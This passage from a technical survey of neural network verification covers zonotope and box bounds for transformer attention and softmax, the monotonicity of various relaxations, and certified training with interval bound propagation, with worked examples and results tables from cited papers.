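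*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still uses the chord slope, in a controller for a simulated quadrotor that carries a load through a gate. A network with tanh layers compresses the 16 numbers describing the quadrotor's state to 8. The controller passes a zonotope of possible states through this network and checks linear safety conditions at the worst point of the result. All five test flights avoided a collision, compared with one of five when the controller checked only the estimated state and two of five when it added a fixed safety margin. The formal guarantee does not yet cover the physical system, because the learned model of its motion is too inaccurate.

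The chord rule is not monotone, so a more accurate state estimate could make the computed safety margin worse. Five flights are too few to show whether this matters in practice.

### Zonotopes in transformer networks

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extended zonotopes to transformer networks with a verifier called DeepT. A transformer network represents each word by a vector, its embedding, and an attention layer combines the vectors of a sentence in four steps:

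1. Three affine maps turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. Zonotopes are exact here.
2. The dot product of one word's query and another word's key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that pair. Both factors depend on the perturbed input.
3. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights.
4. The layer's output for each word is the weighted sum of all the values, which again multiplies uncertain quantities.

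DeepT has abstract transformers for both softmax and the dot product. Bonaert and colleagues also introduced the multi-norm zonotope for perturbations bounded in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the ℓ2 norm (the ordinary distance). Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, so they suit a cube but not a ball. Suppose 128 coordinates each change by r times their own noise symbol. If the symbols are independent, the sum of the coordinates can change by up to 128r. If the squares of the symbols must add up to at most 1, the sum can change by at most √128·r, or about 11.3r. A verifier that encloses an ℓ2 ball in a cube therefore overstates this change by a factor of about 11 before the first layer.

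Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radius was 28 times that of the best earlier method. This ratio of averages does not show how evenly the gain was spread across sentences. The ratio can also depend on the search procedure, because bisection can stop too early when an analysis is not monotone.

DeepT also certified classifiers against attacks that can replace each word with any of its synonyms. A sentence of ten words with three synonyms each has 4¹⁰ variants, more than a million. Bonaert and colleagues report that, for long sequences, checking every variant takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as running DeepT.

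### Dot products

To multiply two affine forms, write them as x = x₀ + Σaᵢeᵢ and y = y₀ + Σbᵢeᵢ. Their product is

xy = x₀y₀ + Σ(x₀bᵢ + y₀aᵢ)eᵢ + ΣΣaᵢbⱼeᵢeⱼ.

The first two parts make up another affine form. The last part contains products of noise symbols, which a zonotope cannot represent, so the verifier bounds it by an interval and replaces it with a new noise symbol. A dot product sums many such products, and one new symbol can cover their total error.

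For example, let a query be q = 1 + e₁ and a key k = 1 − e₁. Their product is 1 − e₁², which lies between 0 and 1. A box gives both factors the range [0, 2] and the product [0, 4]. In the zonotope the linear terms cancel, so only e₁² needs a bound. The bound [−1, 1], which holds for any product of two noise symbols, gives the range [0, 2]. Since a square is never negative, e₁² can be bounded by [0, 1] instead, which gives the exact range [0, 1].

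Even this more careful rule is not monotone. For x = e₁ with range [−1, 1], it gives x² the lower bound 0. For the half [0, 1], where x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, it computes

x² = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₁²,

and the lower bound falls to −0.25. The cause is the moving centre, because the rule's lower line is the tangent to the curve at the centre of the range. When a cube grows around a fixed input, the centres stay fixed in the first attention layer, so the products there are nested. In later layers the centres can move.

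Polynomial zonotopes avoid this loss by keeping products of noise symbols. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which represent the query–key product exactly as a degree-2 polynomial. Softmax still needs an approximation with independent noise symbols. The paper's synthetic experiments use a two-layer network with 1,218 parameters and four words per input.

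Verifiers in the style of CROWN bound a product by planes instead. If q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k in [k_L, k_U], then qk can never exceed either of

A = k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U and B = k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

In the example, these planes are 2q and 2k. Each alone allows a product of 4. Together they limit the product to the smaller of 2q and 2k, which is at most 2 because q + k = 2. However, the minimum of two planes is not linear, and carrying both planes through every later layer would take exponential time.

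Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this by expressing the combination with a ReLU, for which good relaxations already exist. The identity min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B) shows why this helps. Replacing the ReLU by a lower line of slope α gives the upper bound

(1 − α)A + αB,

a mixture of the two planes. With α = 0 it is A, the plane that an earlier verifier by Shi and co-authors always uses, and with α = 1 it is B. In the example, α = ½ gives q + k, so the bound is 2.

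Their verifier, BuFFeT, has a fast version that picks one of the planes by a rule and another that searches for a good mixture. Liu and colleagues tested both on ten models that classify the sentiment of texts from two datasets, including versions of TinyBERT (a compact language model), with 140 robustness tasks per model. BuFFeT was more precise than the verifier by Shi and co-authors on most of the 1,400 tasks. The version with the search gained the most precision but took longer.

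When the ranges shrink, a fixed mixture of planes gives an enclosure contained in the previous one. This is because the gap between plane A and the product, (q − q_L)(k_U − k), does not grow at any point, and neither do the gaps for plane B and the lower planes. A rule that switches planes or a search that stops early can break this containment, as in the earlier cases of zSwitch and α-CROWN.

Products are still a problem when a zonotope has binary noise symbols. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, by Winninger, Urban and Wei, proposes a dot product for the control-theory kind of hybrid zonotope, which has binary symbols and linear constraints. It bounds the products of noise symbols using only the two lower ends and the two upper ends of the factors' ranges. This is safe when each range is symmetric about its centre, but constraints can make a range asymmetric. If two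 factors have centre 0 and range [−1, 3], their product can be as low as −3, but the published formula gives a lower bound of −1. The formula therefore needs a correction before a verifier can rely on it.

### Softmax

For scores s₁, …, sₙ, the i-th softmax weight is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The tightest box is easy to compute. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its lower end comes from the lowest value of its own score and the highest values of the others. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) proves that no tighter interval exists if only the scores' ranges are known. (Its proof of soundness describes softmax as increasing in every score, which is wrong, although the formula handles the other scores correctly.)

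A box does not record how scores vary together. If two scores both equal 2e₁, their softmax weights are always 0.5, but the box gives each weight the range [0.018, 0.982].

A zonotope can pass through the softmax formula one operation at a time: exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. Winninger and colleagues bound the exponential below by a tangent and above by a parallel line. The tangent with the chord's slope gives the enclosure with the smallest area, but its lower bound can be negative. For scores in [−4, 4], the true exponentials lie between 0.018 and 54.6, while this enclosure reaches down to −33.6. The range computed for the denominator may then include zero, which leaves the reciprocal without a finite bound.

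Their remedy moves the point of contact t. The tangent at t stays non-negative on [l, u] if t is at most l + 1, and for the reciprocal the condition is that t is at least u/2. This takes a taller parallelogram. On [−2, 2] the height of the enclosure of the exponential grows from 3.03 to 5.92. When t is exactly l + 1, the lower bound on the exponential is 0, so a sum of exponentials can still have a lower bound of 0. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(sᵢ) avoids this:

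aᵢ = 1/(exp(s₁ − sᵢ) + … + exp(sₙ − sᵢ)).

The denominator includes the term exp(0) = 1, so it is at least 1. The final multiplication is also no longer needed, and noise that shifts all the scores equally cancels in the differences. In the example with two equal scores, the zonotope gives exactly 0.5.

The non-negative exponential rule is not monotone, even for input ranges with the same centre. For example, exp(s) − 0.368s has a true minimum of 0.736, at s = −1. For s in [−2, 2], the rule's lower line touches the exponential curve at s = −1 and gives a lower bound of 0.736. For s in [−1, 1], the line touches the curve at s = 0 and the bound is only 0.368. Taking the smallest derivative as the slope, as DeepZ does for S-shaped functions, gives a monotone rule for the exponential, with bounds of 0.736 on [−1, 1] and −0.059 on [−2, 2]. The output range of this rule is exactly [exp(l), exp(u)],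 so it never reaches zero.

With only two scores, the first weight is simply σ(s₁ − s₂), and DeepZ's sigmoid rule applies directly. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) extends this idea with polynomial zonotopes. For three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two competing scores and sᵢ. Then

aᵢ = σ(−LSE), where LSE = d₁ + softplus(d₂ − d₁)

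and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Every step is now either affine or a function of a single variable, so there is no reciprocal that could fail. If a zonotope analysis took the smallest derivative as the slope for both softplus and sigmoid, the whole softmax step would also be monotone. The paper claims that the literature contained no sound treatment of softmax for sets, but DeepT had presented one five years earlier.

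Separate approximations of the weights also lose the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the difference between two scores ranges over [−1, 1] and both words have the value 10. The weighted sum is then always 10. DeepZ's sigmoid rule, applied to each weight separately, gives

a₁ = 0.5 + 0.197d + 0.034e₂ and a₂ = 0.5 − 0.197d + 0.034e₃,

where d is the difference. The weights can now add up to anything between 0.93 and 1.07, so the output ranges from 9.3 to 10.7. (A box gives 5.4 to 14.6.) Computing the second weight as 1 − a₁ restores the exact answer. The Chebyshev paper keeps shared noise symbols in all the weights and bounds the difference between two weights directly, which preserves part of this relation.

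Softmax also matters outside transformers, because many classifiers use it in their last layer to compute confidence. A property may then apply only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence at least δ. This condition implies linear constraints on the scores. If the softmax output for class y is at least δ, then s_y exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9.

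Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use confidence to compare two versions of a network, such as those before and after pruning (removing some of its weights). They prove that their linear approximation of softmax, though simpler than the earlier one by Athavale and co-authors, is always more precise. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the two networks with a separate zonotope and certified 327% more of these confidence-based queries than α,β-CROWN. This result is for the whole tool, so it does not show how much the softmax approximation contributed.

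### Reducing the number of noise symbols

Attention adds noise symbols much faster than a ReLU layer does. For a sentence of 20 words, with vectors of 128 numbers and a single set of queries, keys and values, the zonotope starts with 2,560 symbols if every number in the input can change independently. The layer then computes 400 scores, 400 exponentials, 20 reciprocals, 400 weights and 2,560 weighted sums, each of which can add a symbol. The resulting zonotope has 2,560 variables and may have 6,340 symbols, and therefore about 16 million coefficients. The formula with score differences is more precise but needs 7,600 exponentials instead of 400.

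A verifier that analyzes many layers therefore has to remove symbols. One simple method replaces several of them with a box error vector like DiffAI's, adding up the absolute values of the removed coefficients for each variable. Every variable keeps its range, but the correlations between variables that came from sharing the removed symbols are lost.

The choice of symbols to remove can make an analysis non-monotone, even if all of its other steps are monotone. Let

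x = a·e₁ + 1.1e₂ and y = a·e₁,

and suppose the verifier folds the symbol with the smaller total coefficient over both variables. The totals are 2a for e₁ and 1.1 for e₂. At a = 0.6 it folds e₂, and x − y has the exact range [−1.1, 1.1]. At a = 0.5 the input set is smaller, but now the verifier folds e₁. The terms in e₁ no longer cancel, and the range grows to [−2.1, 2.1]. A verifier can avoid this reversal by removing the same symbols at every perturbation size.

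Linear constraints sometimes let a verifier remove a symbol without loss. If a constrained zonotope contains the equation e₁ + e₂ = 2e₃, then e₃ is the average of e₁ and e₂, so it stays in [−1, 1]. The verifier can substitute this average everywhere and drop both the symbol and the equation. Finding all such symbols in a shape with binary symbols requires a slow exact solver. Winninger and colleagues instead check each equation separately with interval arithmetic, which is fast but can miss some removable symbols. Their working paper contains no experiments, and they expect that making their relaxations precise enough for large language models will take further work.

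## Networks trained with boxes

In the earlier cases, the network was fixed and the shape was chosen to suit it. Training can instead adjust the weights until a simple shape gives good bounds. Boxes are the least precise shape but have been the most successful for this kind of training. At large perturbation sizes, box-trained networks reach a higher certified accuracy (the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust) than networks trained with DeepZ or CROWN.

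### Training on a box bound

Ordinary training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy ln(1 + Σ exp(f_j(x) − f_y(x))), where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes j. Box training bounds this loss over a whole cube of inputs:

1. Propagate the cube of half-width ε around a training image through the network as a box.
2. Fold the subtraction into the last layer to get an upper bound d_j on f_j − f_y for each wrong class.
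3. Compute ln(1 + Σ exp(d_j)), which is at least as large as the loss at any input in the cube.
4. Differentiate this number with respect to the weights, through the interval formulas, and update the weights.

Training on the full cube from the start is unstable, so the original method raises ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the data (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). It also minimises κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the box loss, and lowers κ during training.

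A hand calculation shows what the gradient does to the weights. Suppose that near x = 1 the margin is ax + bx, where the two terms come from different active neurons, with a = 3 and b = −2. For ε = 0.1 the true minimum of the margin is 0.9. The box treats the terms as independent and gets 0.5. Its bound is

a + b − 0.1(|a| + |b|),

which improves at a rate of 0.9 as a rises and 1.1 as b rises, because raising b also shrinks |b|. One gradient step of size 1 on the loss moves the weights to 3.34 and −1.58, and |a| + |b| falls from 5 to 4.92. With the exact bound, 0.9(a + b), both weights rise equally and |a| + |b| stays at 5. Only the box bound makes the gradient remove weights that cancel each other.

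### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks with five relaxations and certified each one with the relaxation used to train it. One of them, hBox, treats each ReLU as DiffAI's zBox does, with slope 0 if the neuron is unstable. Another, CROWN-IBP (R), computes the ranges of hidden neurons with boxes and uses CROWN only for the final bound.

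To measure tightness, they computed the area under the certified accuracy curve of an ordinary MNIST network for ε from 0 to 0.07. The second column below gives this area divided by 0.07, which is the average share of images certified. The last four columns give the certified accuracy of convolutional networks after training. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

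| Relaxation | Ordinary network | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.3 | SVHN, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10% | yes | low | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 25% | no | low | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 31% | no | high | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 43% | yes | high | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
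| CROWN | 48% | no | high | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

The relaxation that certifies the fewest images on an ordinary network produces the best trained networks. This is the paradox of certified training.

hBox is provably at least as tight as the box on every network, so it certifies at least 86.8% of the MNIST images on the box-trained network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent failed to find better weights that existed. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights.

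**Continuity** means that a small change in the weights never makes a bound jump. Jovanović and colleagues give an example with an input x in [−1, 1] and two identical neurons a = b = ReLU(x + w), where w is a trainable bias. As w rises past zero, CROWN's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and its lower bound on a + 1 drops from 1 to 0. With hBox, the lower bound on b − a approaches −2 as w rises towards 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, x cancels, and the bound jumps to 0. The gradient just before a jump gives no information about the value after it. Jovanović and colleagues prove that box and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights for every network.

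**Sensitivity** measures how complicated a bound is between jumps. Shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient, and every bound becomes a polynomial in δ or a ratio of two polynomials. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For the box and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) is itself a ratio, and adding M ratios with different denominators can multiply the degree by M. For DeepZ and CROWN the degree can reach

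2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. Four hidden layers of 100 neurons give 5.4 billion. Functions of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. The formula is only a worst case, however, and a high degree with tiny coefficients would do no harm.

The two properties fit the table, since every relaxation other than the box lacks at least one of them. This is weak evidence, because the five relaxations differ in several ways at once. A more controlled experiment in the same paper loosens the box. One version widens every interval by a constant before each ReLU. Other versions widen the intervals by a smaller amount that jumps as the bounds change, so they are tighter but discontinuous. At one setting, the constant version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average over four runs. A version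 with few jumps certified 78.3%, and versions with 100 and 300 times as many jumps certified 68.0% and 24.9%. Frequent jumps clearly hurt training, but a few jumps did less harm than the tighter bounds did good.

The paradox is also weaker or absent in some settings. On a fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.3, box training reached 74.0% with the best of ten random seeds but averaged 70.7%, about the same as the 70.5% from a single run of CROWN-IBP (R). At ε = 0.1 on that network, DeepZ training reached at least 92.5%, against 89.5% for box training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes boxes as good for large ε and linear relaxations as good for small ε. Its method, CROWN-IBP, starts with CROWN-IBP (R) bounds and gradually shifts to box bounds. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, it reached 77.9% on the fully connected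 network at ε = 0.3.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) starts from the same diagnosis but keeps the tight relaxation and smooths the loss. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at given weights with the average loss over random weights nearby. This turns a jump like CROWN's at w = 0 into a steep but continuous slope, so the gradient near the jump points towards the better side.

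### Jumps in the weights and reversals in ε

Discontinuity and non-monotonicity are separate defects. A discontinuity appears when ε stays fixed and the weights change. A reversal appears when the weights stay fixed and ε changes. All four combinations occur:

| Relaxation | Continuous in the weights | Monotone in ε |
|---|---|---|
| Box | yes | yes |
| hBox | no | yes |
| DeepZ | yes | no |
| CROWN | no | no |

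hBox is monotone because its slope for unstable neurons is fixed. In the example with two identical neurons, fix w = 1 and let x range over [−ε, ε]. The lower bound on b − a is 0 up to ε = 1, drops to −2 just above it, and keeps falling. DeepZ changes its slope gradually, which avoids the jump but allows reversals.

Discontinuity with respect to the weights matters only during training, but monotonicity in ε also matters afterwards. Many researchers train with a slightly larger ε than they test with, for example 2.2/255 for training and 2/255 for testing, and only a monotone analysis guarantees that inputs certified at the larger ε are also certified at the smaller one.

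### How the weights adapt to the box

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how much precision box propagation loses on a given network. They divide the width of the smallest box around the true outputs by the width of the box computed layer by layer. This ratio, which they also call tightness, is 1 when propagation adds no extra width. Unlike the tightness of a relaxation, it is a property of the network.

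For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε and the half-widths computed with boxes are |W₂||W₁|ε. In the first formula, terms of opposite sign can cancel in the product W₂W₁ before the absolute value is taken. In the two-layer calculation at the start of the report, the sum z₁ + z₂ had a true range of [−2, 2] and a box range of [−4, 4], so its tightness is 0.5.

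The two widths agree for every input box exactly when, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them share a sign. If all the weights are non-zero, this condition forces the signs in any two-by-two block of W₂W₁ to multiply to a positive number. The matrix of the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) has three positive entries and one negative, so no such network can compute the map with exact boxes. In a ten-by-ten matrix, only 19 of the 100 signs are free.

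Random weights are far from this condition. For two random linear layers with hidden width d, the tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove for deep linear networks that a small gradient step on the part of the loss added by the box never lowers the tightness. They assume that the inputs are at most 1 in size, the tightness is the same for all input-output pairs, and changing the weights affects the true widths much less, in relative terms, than the computed ones.

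For ReLU networks, the ratio is measured for very small cubes, in which no neuron is unstable. On a small MNIST network, this measurement differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1. The table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT uses no box bounds, IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on them, and SABR propagates a smaller box inside the cube.

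| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard / certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard / certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.001 | 81.2% / not measured | 0.007 | 69.3% / not measured |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
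| Box | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.) On the adversarially trained network, the computed box is about 1,000 times too wide at 2/255. On the box-trained network, it is 25% too wide at 2/255 and 2% too wide at 8/255. Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the two methods with the highest certified accuracy have a tightness below 0.04, so a network doesn't need tight boxes to be certifiable if a stronger verifier produces the final proof.

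Box training works better with wide networks than with deep ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers, while extra width kept improving it. Narrow layers are a particular problem. Suppose a linear network compresses a very high-dimensional input to 100 random directions and then reconstructs it. If the data lie in those 100 dimensions, the network reproduces every data point exactly, but layer-by-layer propagation produces a box about 64 times wider than the input box. Even the smallest possible box around the output is 8 times wider than the input box.

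### When a linear relaxation is looser than the box

On box-trained networks, CROWN often gives looser bounds than the box, although its bounds are normally tighter. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trace this to the choice of the line that bounds each activation from below, and state a condition that prevents it. For any increasing activation function σ, CROWN is at least as tight as the box if, over the whole input range [l, u] of every neuron, its lower line stays at or above σ(l) and its upper line stays at or below σ(u).

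For an unstable ReLU, the only lower line that meets this condition is y = 0. The top edge of the triangle relaxation is a valid upper line. CROWN's usual rule violates the condition whenever u is larger than |l|, because it then uses a lower line of slope 1. For the margin ReLU(x) + 0.1 with x in [−0.9, 1.1], the box gives the true minimum of 0.1, whereas CROWN gives −0.8 and DeepZ gives about −0.4. Linear relaxations gain precision from cancellation between neurons. Box training removes most of that cancellation, but CROWN and DeepZ can still allow negative ReLU outputs, which are impossible.

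Lyu and colleagues tested both rules on a box-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. CROWN itself needed too much memory, so they used three cheaper variants. LBP passes linear bounds forward through the network layer by layer. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden ranges from boxes, CROWN-LBP takes them from LBP, and both apply CROWN at the end. The table gives the verified error, the share of images for which the verifier finds no proof.

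| Lower line | Box | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's usual rule | 70.10% | 85.66% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Always y = 0 | 70.10% | 70.01% | 70.05% | 69.98% |

With the usual rule, LBP's error grows with each layer, so its average lower bound on the margin was about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for the box.

DeepZ fails the condition at every unstable neuron, because its lower line λx is negative for negative x. zBox meets it but loses the correlations that a positive slope would keep. Taking the tighter of DeepZ's and the box's final bounds also restores the guarantee.

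Jovanović and colleagues found the same effect. On their box-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the box certified 86.8% of the images. DeepZ and CROWN certified 46.7% and 12.4%, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which method because the published table appears to swap their columns. At ε = 0.1, the box led by only about two percentage points. On a DeepZ-trained network at ε = 0.3, the box certified 0.4%.

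Even with the lower line y = 0, linear bounds barely improve on the box here, because most neurons in the box-trained network are dead, meaning that their inputs are never positive and they always output zero. Both methods treat such neurons identically. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons in an ordinary network were unstable. Dead neurons block perturbations, but they also block gradients and leave the network less able to represent complex functions. Lyu and colleagues designed an activation function that is also flat above a trainable point, so that a neuron can become insensitive to perturbations without outputting zero. With box training at 2/255, this function reduced the verified error on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 47.8%.

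### What boxes can and cannot represent

Despite the fall in standard accuracy, ReLU networks that boxes can certify are able to approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, as Baader and co-authors proved in 2020. The inputs must be bounded because no ReLU network can stay close to a function such as x² as x grows without limit. The theorem does not limit the size of the network or show that training will find such a network. Mirman and co-authors proved a limit in 2022. In Mao and colleagues' summary, boxes cannot precisely approximate functions that have points of non-invertibility, such as the turning point of |x|.

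A hand calculation with |x| on [−1, 1] shows how both results can hold. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| exactly. On the interval [−r, r], the true range is [0, r], but box analysis gives [0, 2r] because it adds the intervals of the two ReLU terms, each [0, r].

No network with one hidden layer can avoid this loss of precision and still have exact boxes on both sides of zero. Exact boxes require every active neuron to contribute a rising term just to the right of zero and a falling term just to the left. A neuron that is active on both sides contributes the same slope to both, so that slope must be zero. The rising and falling terms therefore come from different neurons, and the box adds their maxima.

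A second hidden layer makes the error smaller. Divide the heights from 0 to 1 into N slices, numbered from k = 0 to N − 1, and let slice k compute

min(1/N, ReLU(x − k/N) + ReLU(−x − k/N)).

One more ReLU computes the minimum, since min(c, s) = c − ReLU(c − s). The slices add up to |x|. The box still doubles the sum inside a slice, but the cap of 1/N stops the excess from accumulating, and slices that start above r contribute nothing. The upper bound on [−r, r] is then at most r + 1/(2N), so adding slices brings the error as close to zero as desired, as in the first theorem. For any N, however, the box still returns twice the true range on a small enough interval around zero.

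Neither theorem is about training. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof by Wang and co-authors that box training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. That optimum minimises the box loss but does not necessarily have the best accuracy.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

Current methods use boxes less strictly. A training loss does not have to be sound, because a complete verifier can check the finished network. This allows training to bound only part of the cube, or to mix the box bound with an attack:

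- **SABR** finds an adversarial input and propagates a small box that contains it. The size of the box, as a fraction of the cube, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.
- **CC-IBP** takes each margin at the adversarial input and its box bound, averages them with weights 1 − α and α, and computes the loss from the average.
- **MTL-IBP** computes the two losses separately and averages those.

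*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a teacher network with the same architecture, trained only on adversarial examples. The method, CC-Dist, adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty on the distance between the last hidden layers of the two networks. The penalty mixes the distance at an adversarial input with a box bound on the largest distance.

The table shows standard and certified accuracy for seven-layer convolutional networks. The first row comes from Mao and colleagues, and the others come from De Palma, who used a different complete verifier.

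| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 67.9% / 55.9% | 47.4% / 34.2% | 25.3% / 19.5% |
| IBP-R | 79.6% / 60.8% | not tested | 41.1% / 26.0% |
| SABR | 79.4% / 63.5% | 52.3% / 35.2% | 41.1% / 26.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 63.2% | 54.2% / 35.1% | 41.2% / 26.4% |
| CC-IBP | 79.8% / 63.5% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 41.3% / 26.5% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |

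The newer methods improve both standard and certified accuracy considerably at the smaller perturbation sizes. At 8/255, they raise standard accuracy by five to eight points but certified accuracy by only about one point. De Palma notes that networks whose architecture limits how fast the output can change do better at this size, and suspects a fundamental limitation of ReLU networks. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% standard and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

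The teacher networks show why some use of boxes is still necessary. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.2% standard accuracy, and 73.3% of its answers withstood a strong set of attacks. Yet the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for the network trained with CC-Dist.

Small differences in such tables depend heavily on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting a single pair of standard and certified accuracies per method is misleading, because each method can trade one for the other. They automatically searched all the training settings of each method, with 300 trials per benchmark, and compared the best trade-offs found. Older methods had been poorly tuned in earlier papers. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, plain box training and CROWN-IBP gave the best trade-offs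 at higher standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best at higher certified accuracy, but the differences were modest overall. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR was better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

They also found that researchers commonly tune these settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, every method did worse on the test set, so published accuracies obtained by test-set tuning are probably too high. Long verification times added little. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the best trade-offs unchanged, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.
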